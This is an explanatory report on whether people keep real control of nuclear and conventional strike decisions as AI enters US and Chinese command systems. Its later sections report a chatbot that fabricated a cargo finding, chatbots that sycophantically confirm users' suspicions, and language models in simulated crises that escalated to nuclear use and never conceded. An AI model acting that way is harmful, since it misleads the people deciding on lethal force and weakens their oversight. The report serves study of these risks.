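# Human control of nuclear and strike decisions in the age of AGI, and whether the United States and China could verify or limit an AI breakthrough

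## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters them

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide whether to use its own nuclear weapons, and carry out that decision. In the United States the president alone decides. In China the order comes from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Some of the American sensors used to detect an attack already use artificial intelligence (AI), and the US military is exploring its use in the analysis and advice given to the president. In November 2024 the leaders of both states affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this leaves open what such control requires when software supplies the warning and the options. A related question is whether either state could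 tell that the other had made a decisive advance in AI, and whether a treaty could limit such an advance.

No treaty now limits the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, lapsed in February 2026 without a successor (*Nuclear Arsenal of China*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Their organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, put the American total at about 3,700 and the Russian at about 4,300, Breaking Defense reported in December 2025. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). AI develops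 much faster than nuclear arsenals or the diplomacy around them. Developers release markedly more capable systems within months, whereas China began its three new missile fields in 2020 and, by the Pentagon's estimate, had loaded more than 100 of their 320 silos five years later.

### From warning to launch

The American procedure is better documented than the Chinese one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from official papers and interviews with people who had worked in it, including Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. How quickly the procedure must move depends on the incoming missile's flight time. The Congressional Research Service, which writes background papers for Congress, estimates that an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes, and a missile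 from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines within seconds, and ground stations pass the data to command posts in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. More capable systems could give decision-makers more time by sifting large volumes of satellite, radar and other signals.

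Officers then assess whether the signal is an attack. Within minutes of the launch, the warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain check the satellite reading by a different physical method, a safeguard that specialists call dual phenomenology. According to Knight-Boyle, radar detects an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched, so a president in a hurry might decide before the radar reading arrives. AI could merge both streams with intelligence reports into one estimate of what is coming and where it will land. An error at this stage would affect later decisions, because everyone further along works from the assessment. The assessment is uncertain even without AI. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that in early warning "there is almost no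 such thing as absolute certainty".

If the teams' confidence is high enough, an emergency conference begins. It normally moves up through the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the president, though in a massive surprise attack the officers on duty would probably bring in the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon command centre convenes a formal decision conference. AI would serve here as decision support, supplying warnings, analysis or options to the person who decides. It might summarise the evidence or compare the likely results of each option. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists two hazards directly relevant to this stage. A generative model can produce false content that sounds confident, and people may rely on a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation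 bias.

A military aide carries the president's "black book" of prepared strike options in a briefcase called the "football". The president can pick an option, wait, or ask for something else. Strategic Command can draft a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a new plan with hundreds would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers and planners must review it. AI planning software could shorten that work considerably, but it would then also shape which choices the president sees.

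There is much less for AI to do in authentication. The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. These steps can take as little as one minute.

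Launch crews receive the message within seconds, compare its codes with those in their safes, and turn their keys at the set time. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire, so the other three could not stop a launch by refusing. The ICBMs can launch two minutes after the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. Nobody can recall either kind of missile. Automation could in principle replace the crews, removing the last people from the chain, although these officers already have almost no information to judge whether an order is lawful or wise.

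Estimates differ on how much of the half-hour the president would have to decide. Both Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service cite estimates of less than ten minutes. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves two or three minutes at best, after officers have confirmed that an attack is under way and reserved enough time to launch the American ICBMs before they are destroyed. An attack from a nearby submarine would leave less time. If the missile's flight takes 15 minutes and launching the ICBMs takes two, 13 minutes remain for detection, assessment, conference and decision together.

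The haste comes from the ICBMs, which sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows. A president who wants to use them may have to do so before the attack lands. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can take off early, so the president could also wait. Critics argue that keeping missiles on high alert to launch under attack pushes a president towards firing on a warning that may be false. Defenders answer that the option to launch promptly strengthens deterrence and does not oblige a president to use it. The former launch officer Blair (2007) described much of the decision process as "quasi-automatic", a way of going to war by checklist. If that description is right, AI would enter a procedure in which people already follow a script under extreme pressure, and saving a few minutes at the sensor stage could help the president more than better advice at the end.

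### Who may order nuclear use

The American president's power to order a nuclear strike is called sole authority. The National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

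The United States has never promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. A president could therefore start the process with no incoming missile, and the timetable above would not apply. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes a procedure that can involve extensive planning and regular briefings, or take only minutes if an attack seems imminent. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if there were no incoming missile, he would first have asked why anyone was discussing nuclear weapons at all. People would question an AI system's advice in the same way, and they would have time to check it.

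China's official account of its procedure is short. In an April 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the government described command as "highly centralized" and said that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert until the Central Military Commission raises it. Outside analysts have reconstructed six stages. Forces begin in everyday readiness and pass through three rising levels of preparation. At the highest level, designated base commanders gain authority to launch once they receive a formal order. A preparatory order with precise timing comes next, followed by the launch order.

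China has traditionally had no need to run through these stages in minutes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, it stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which in effect delays retaliation by hours or possibly days. The delay fits the no-first-use policy China has declared since its first nuclear test in 1964. China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and not to use or threaten to use them against states that have none.

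Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, finds that China still keeps to this policy in doctrine and practice. Her evidence includes missile exercises that assume an enemy has already struck with nuclear weapons. But she also finds that the policy has long had qualifications. A 2004 Chinese military text lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities and threats to the regime among the situations in which China might make nuclear threats, and she thinks the leadership would probably consider dropping the policy if its survival were at stake. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

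### China's reported move towards launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before the first of them explodes. The Pentagon believes that China is building this capability under the name "early warning counterstrike". Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, summarises the Pentagon's claims that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and that missiles probably fill more than 100 of the new silos. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary version.

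The safest reading is that China is acquiring the means to launch on warning but has not shown that this is its standing practice. Korda's team searched commercial satellite images and could not confirm that China had loaded so many silos, though the Pentagon may rely on other intelligence. Kristensen and colleagues argue that the new equipment could just as well be for dispersing forces in a crisis and protecting them from a surprise attack. But they also report a 2021 exercise in which a battalion commander, told that a missile would hit his unit in five minutes, fired at once instead of evacuating. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit was nuclear.

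Such a practice could formally comply with a no-first-use policy, since the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would have started the nuclear war. The risk therefore depends on how reliable the warning is, and analysts disagree about China's ability to confirm one. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks confirmation by two kinds of sensor. Korda takes the Pentagon's description of satellites and large radars working together as a sign that China is developing it. Richter and Tom also find Chinese experts optimistic that AI can tell real warnings from false ones. Richter and Tom expect Beijing to prefer such technical remedies to political safeguards that would slow the response, but they consider automated retaliation unlikely.

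### Nuclear and conventional strikes

Commanders at many levels can order conventional strikes under rules their superiors set, and in a war they may do so many times a day. A nuclear order comes from a country's top leadership, and no leader has given one since 1945 outside exercises. AI that proposes targets can therefore affect far more conventional decisions than nuclear ones. A mistake in one conventional decision could kill people, but it would not by itself start a nuclear exchange.

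The separation is weaker in a war between nuclear powers. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and no early-warning system can detect which kind an incoming missile carries. The Pentagon also thinks China might consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command system. A commander who accepts an AI-generated list of conventional targets could therefore trigger a nuclear decision without meaning to.

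### Terms for the AI question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and the United States and China have not agreed on one. Compute is the computation used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, often using thousands of chips for weeks or months.

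Monitoring means collecting evidence about what another state is doing, as Korda's team does when it studies images of Chinese silos. Verification means using such evidence to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. No agreement limits those silos, so there is no compliance to verify yet.

Arms control agreements limit weapons or their use. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or an advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. China took such a step in September 2024 when it notified the United States, France and some other countries before firing an ICBM into the Pacific, though it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. The Pentagon sees no sign that China wants to make such notices to the United States a regular arrangement.

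## What it means for a human to control a strike decision

Writers on military automation describe a person's role by its place in a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is on. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) uses this last idea to define an automated nuclear launch system as a computer system that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention.

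Software could match an incoming attack to one of the president's prepared options. If it waits for approval before sending the order, the president is in the loop. If it sends the order after two minutes unless the president cancels it, the president is on the loop, and the strike would go ahead even if the president were asleep, cut off or undecided. This difference can disappear even if the software stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that automation bias can turn a person who makes the final decision into one who merely observes AI-generated decisions.

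### Formal authority and effective control

A person has formal authority over a strike if the rules require that person's approval. Effective control is harder to achieve because it requires sound information, enough time, an understanding of what the system did, and real power to refuse.

Information is sound if it is accurate enough to act on and some of it reaches the person from outside the system in question. If AI has merged the warning data into one estimate, a president who asks two advisers may get the same estimate from both. The person has enough time if they can question the evidence as well as hear it.

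To understand a system's assessment, the person needs to know what the system measured, roughly how it reached the assessment, and when it tends to fail, but does not need to follow every calculation. AI differs from older warning software most in how well people can understand it. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), people are uneasy about AI in this field because they do not normally know how such a system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

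A person has the power to refuse if their refusal would take effect and leave them a tolerable alternative. A single American missile crew lacks this power because other crews can fire its missiles.

Arguably, no president has ever fully met these conditions. Presidents already depend on officers whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and they may have less than ten minutes to decide. An AI system should therefore be compared with the present procedure, including its faults. A useful test of human control is still whether the person could have noticed and decided differently if the evidence had pointed the other way. If not, the person's approval adds nothing to the system's output.

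### Always and never

States demand that their nuclear weapons always launch when the proper authority orders it and never launch otherwise. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) calls this the always/never dilemma, a phrase from the political scientist Peter Feaver. His colleague Scott Sagan, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought it was impossible for American commanders to meet both demands.

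Measures that help with one demand usually hurt the other. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in some circumstances, so that a strike on Washington would not prevent retaliation. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* identifies a drawback of such delegation, which is that a leader authorises military action without knowing exactly when or how commanders will use the authority. Arceneaux argues that delegating to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely.

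Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In peacetime, their missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a separate "preliminary command".

Automation that reduces one risk can increase another. An electronic lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but a faulty lock could block a valid order. A system that launches when the leaders are dead makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes the people who might have noticed that the attack was not real. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) argues that priorities should differ from those of the Cold War, and that states should avoid reviving dangerous features that once seemed necessary.

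### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer signalled that a missile had taken off from the United States, and within minutes the count rose to five. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite's images did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported a false alarm. An investigating commission reportedly found later that the software had misprocessed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

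Petrov had several reasons for his judgment. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had been in service only since the previous December. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was still far from sure. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

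Petrov therefore met the conditions for control reasonably well, though time was the weakest. The computer's information was wrong, but he could compare it with the images and what he knew about American strategy. He understood that the system was new and unproven. He also had the power to call the alarm false. However, WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thought protocol required Petrov to report an attack.

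Petrov, however, controlled only an assessment and could not launch anything. Podvig thinks popular accounts have "somewhat exaggerated" the danger, because the computer's alarm probably went up the whole chain of command automatically, as earlier false alarms had, and higher centres would probably have recognised it as false without him. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this reading, the delay built into the procedure protected the world at least as much as Petrov did.

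The system's bad reputation also helped. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not obey it. Officers who had used a nearly flawless system for years might have been slower to doubt it.

### Perimeter and its human crew

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter used command missiles that could transmit a launch order to missiles in their silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. The better evidence suggests that a human crew remained part of the system, although Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic.

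According to Podvig, the leadership would send the preliminary command in a crisis. This authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, gives nearly the same conditions and says duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch the command missiles.

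Soviet engineers did design an automatic version. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told an American interviewer in 1993 that his team had designed a trigger using seismic, light and radiation sensors. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his account. By his account, senior officials approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently as chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". The record is a summary from notes, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Podvig also concludes, from Soviet documents, that the system never operated automatically. The documents show that officials discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the adversary about it, but the idea lacked support among the leadership.

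Other accounts conflict with this. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), a blog post, interviews with former Soviet officials show that Perimeter may have been fully automatic and that some of the officials doubted it was ever fully deployed. The research institute RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership. That description could fit a system in which a junior officer gives the final order. Perimeter's present state is also unclear. Viktor Yesin, a former commander in Russia's missile forces, has said that it is improved and functioning, but Warrior Maven points out that he did not explain either word.

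If officers were in the bunker, they were in the loop, but it is much less certain that they had effective control. They would have known that the ground had shaken and that Moscow was silent, but perhaps not who had attacked or whether the war was already over. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom they had not to launch. A crew ordered to launch once three conditions were met would have been more like a part of the machine than a decision-maker.

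### A president with six minutes

Perimeter's officers would have had too little information, but a president with a very good AI adviser could have a different problem. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide. Suppose an AI adviser reports an attack within those six minutes and recommends a response. In tests, it caught every simulated attack and raised a false alarm for only one in 1,000 harmless signals. Only the president can approve the launch.

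The likelihood that a warning is real depends on both the adviser's record and how often the signals it examines come from real attacks. If one signal in 10,000 comes from a real attack, the adviser will on average report that attack and about ten false ones, so a given warning has roughly a 9 percent chance of being true. If the country is already in a desperate war and one signal in ten is real, the same warning is more than 99 percent likely to be true. Petrov was making this kind of judgment when he asked himself whether a surprise attack was plausible. Since nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, the adviser's perfect score on attacks can come only from simulations.

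The president could ask the AI adviser for its reasons but would have little time in six minutes to check whether they were true. Refusing would be legally simple, but the president would have to overrule a system with a better record than any officer's while believing that millions of lives were at stake.

Some would say that the president should defer to such an AI adviser, as a patient defers to a good surgeon, and deference can be compatible with control. A president who had studied the system in calm conditions, knew its weak points and had settled in advance what would count against its advice could accept that advice and still be the one deciding. Without that preparation, a president who first encountered the system during the alarm could do little more than endorse its advice.

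The case also changes if the president can wait. Six minutes may be the deadline for using the silo-based missiles, but the president could still retaliate with submarines after that.

### The argument for automating retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin draw the opposite lesson from the shortage of time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Deterrence works only if a rival expects an attack on the United States to bring nuclear retaliation.
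2. New weapons could leave too little warning for a president to respond, or a strike on the leadership could leave nobody to decide.
3. An AI-based system could detect the attack and carry out a response that the president had chosen beforehand.
4. The other ways of dealing with the problem are worse or do not solve it.

War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* endorses automation outright, which the same writers had presented about five years earlier, in 2019, as one option among several. In peacetime, the president would go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, it would find the closest match and authorise the launch. The writers oppose using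 general AI for any of this.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that leaders will have less warning of an attack. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ICBM but slower over a long route, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten coastal cities but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but O'Brien notes that this has been true for decades. This last argument is weaker than the others because there may still be no good defense against a long-standing danger.

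Short warning also matters less if the United States does not need to fire quickly. Winnefeld (2019), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. O'Brien points to the submarines that are always at sea. Lowther and McGiffin accept that a stronger ability to retaliate after an attack could deter one, but object that many Americans would die before the United States responded. Automated retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight, so it could save those people only by deterring the attack, and submarines that can survive an attack also provide that deterrence.

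The strongest argument for automation is that surviving weapons are useless if no order reaches them. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their own communications and missiles to work after an attack. Podvig disagrees about Soviet planning as a whole, citing a document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive but that these could still destroy 80 American targets.

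A country can protect a strike order while keeping a person in charge of it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, refuelling the president's aircraft in flight, and letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if their government is gone. The United States once had rockets that could broadcast a launch message after an attack, but someone still had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*.

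The third premise is that the system would work, but bad data could make it fail. O'Brien expects an enemy to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to destroy many of them once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different design assess each signal and pass it on only if they all agree. If three programs each misread one harmless signal in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will misread the same one only once in a billion signals. But if one faulty satellite feeds all three, they could fail together far more often. Keeping the separate radar check, as Lowther and McGiffin want, would reduce this risk. They would also require a person to step in when the algorithms disagree. That safeguard could fail if an attack has left nobody able to step in, which is the case for which they want the automatic mode.

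They could still say that the president remains in control, having chosen every response in advance. The president would have had time, advice and the power to choose differently, but no information about the actual attack. The system would apply the nearest option even if it fit the attack poorly. A submarine commander who opens a letter of last resort can at least consider whether its instructions suit the circumstances. O'Brien also objects on moral grounds that a computer should not decide on the deaths of millions, because nobody can hold it accountable.

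*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that states may bring AI into decisions about war in response to threats that AI sellers have exaggerated, and so replace one problem with a worse one.

Automation could also attract a government by making its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state would usually be suicidal, so a rival may doubt that any leader would do it. A machine that launches regardless removes that doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea by surveying British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to intervene. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Automated threats had an added advantage over non-automated ones in some comparisons, but they call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent", and survey answers are a limited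 guide to what leaders would do in a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems. Compared with vague threats, automated threats also made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to disarm. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of Parliament showed no significant difference on that question.

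## Whether a final human decision is enough

A common defence of military AI is that a person still makes the final decision. This rule stops a machine from starting a strike by itself, but it stops a mistaken strike only if that person can tell that something is wrong and has the time and power to act. In spring 2026, according to CNN, a false report led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship, even though people made every decision.

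### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The error began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynet's retelling of the CNN story. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, but the difference may be small. A former senior official, quoted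 in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. This step added no evidence, but it probably made the finding look more reliable, because military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. They had less reason to question it than if they had seen it as a chatbot's answer.

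The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials took a closer look at the report and the evidence behind it. They found that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Neither Ynet nor Hindustan Times explains what prompted this late check. It may have been luck, since officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

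The whole account rests on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the move towards an interception to four sources, but the preparations to board to only two. Ynet attributes both to all four. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how easy the mistake was to spot. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's guess about how China would have reacted. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

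If the account is right, it gives some support to both sides. People caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. But people had accepted the report at each earlier stage, and they caught the mistake only because they still had time to look again. A president deciding whether to launch under attack might not have that time.

### Review time in the Iran war

AI can also weaken human review by giving people more decisions to make. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes.

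The time available for each approval depends on how many people share the work. A day has 1,440 minutes, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have about 1.4 minutes for each. The table shows how this changes with more reviewers. All the reviewer numbers are assumed.

| Reviewers working at any moment (assumed) | Minutes per target if one person reviews it | Minutes each if two people review it separately |
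|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 50 | 72 | 36 |

These averages don't show that the actual review was careless. Planners may have approved many of the targets before the war, when they would have had far more time to review each one, and some targets need much more checking than others. But the calculation does show that "a human approved it" could mean anything from a glance to an hour of review, depending on staffing.

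A shortage of targeting specialists could weaken human review. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for these jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's report on his interview with the Los Angeles Times. If software produces more targets and the number of specialists stays the same, each target gets less attention.

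The worst known error of the campaign was a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed about 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), also citing CNN, says Central Command ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date.

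People disagree about whether to blame AI. The three senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on old geographical data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who hold humans responsible. Both accounts could be partly right, because software may have passed on a bad record that people should have corrected. Either way, human approval did not prevent the strike. More time would not have helped a reviewer who only compared the coordinates with the same old database. The reviewer needed a recent image, or someone willing to act on the warning. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

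### Why people accept a machine's answer

Even a person with enough time to check an AI's output may not do so. A January study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, described in Defense One (2026), found that people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results or using their own judgment. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". This goes further than automation bias because these users knew about the error.

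A February study from Princeton examined chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. It found that a popular chatbot's default responses affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", as quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). An officer who already suspects a ship of carrying weapons parts could ask a chatbot whether the manifest fits that suspicion and become more certain without learning anything. The officer could then sincerely report having checked the suspicion.

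Neither finding comes from a nuclear command post. Military training might make officers more sceptical than ordinary chatbot users, but a crisis might leave them less able to check the AI's output. Still, intelligence officials described similar behaviour after the ship incident. Veterans told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may trust it too readily. One source said the false report was not an isolated case.

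Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts may stop using the intuition they need to recognise rare exceptions. Petrov relied partly on such intuition when he judged the 1983 alarm to be false.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A person might check the facts carefully and still receive advice that leans towards escalation. This could already matter for nuclear forces. An internal Pentagon memo hinted that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, though this does not show that a language model advises anyone on nuclear strikes. Researchers have studied how such a model might behave by having models play national leaders in invented crises.

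*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Payne objects that such studies usually involve a single decision or very simple rewards, so they cannot show how models behave as a crisis develops.

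Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

The models acted as leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Only that model was told that the action was unintended.

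The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Tactical use here means using nuclear weapons in the theatre of fighting, and strategic war means a full nuclear exchange.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
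| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 7 percent means one case and 14 percent means two, because each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. With so few cases, the frequent tactical use is the stronger result.

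Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it restrained, and might have chosen it to advise a leader who always has to decide by a deadline.

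The models never chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the nuclear threats and attacks whose outcomes Payne could trace.

The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but some of their worst mistakes came near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic strikes and won. A user who trusted Claude's forecasts because of its good record would have been surprised when an accurate forecast mattered most.

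The games show that the same model can look cautious in one setting and aggressive in another. But the percentages are not reliable estimates of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war, because there were few games and the models were playing leaders instead of advising them. The instructions described one side's leader as unpredictable, which may have encouraged risk-taking. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and newer models may behave differently.

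Later work suggests that even small changes in a question can affect a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict over a fictional resource and varied only the language of the prompt. Its title suggests that the language affected the recommendation. Only one side in the scenario had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate, so an attack was easier than it would be in any crisis between the United States and China.

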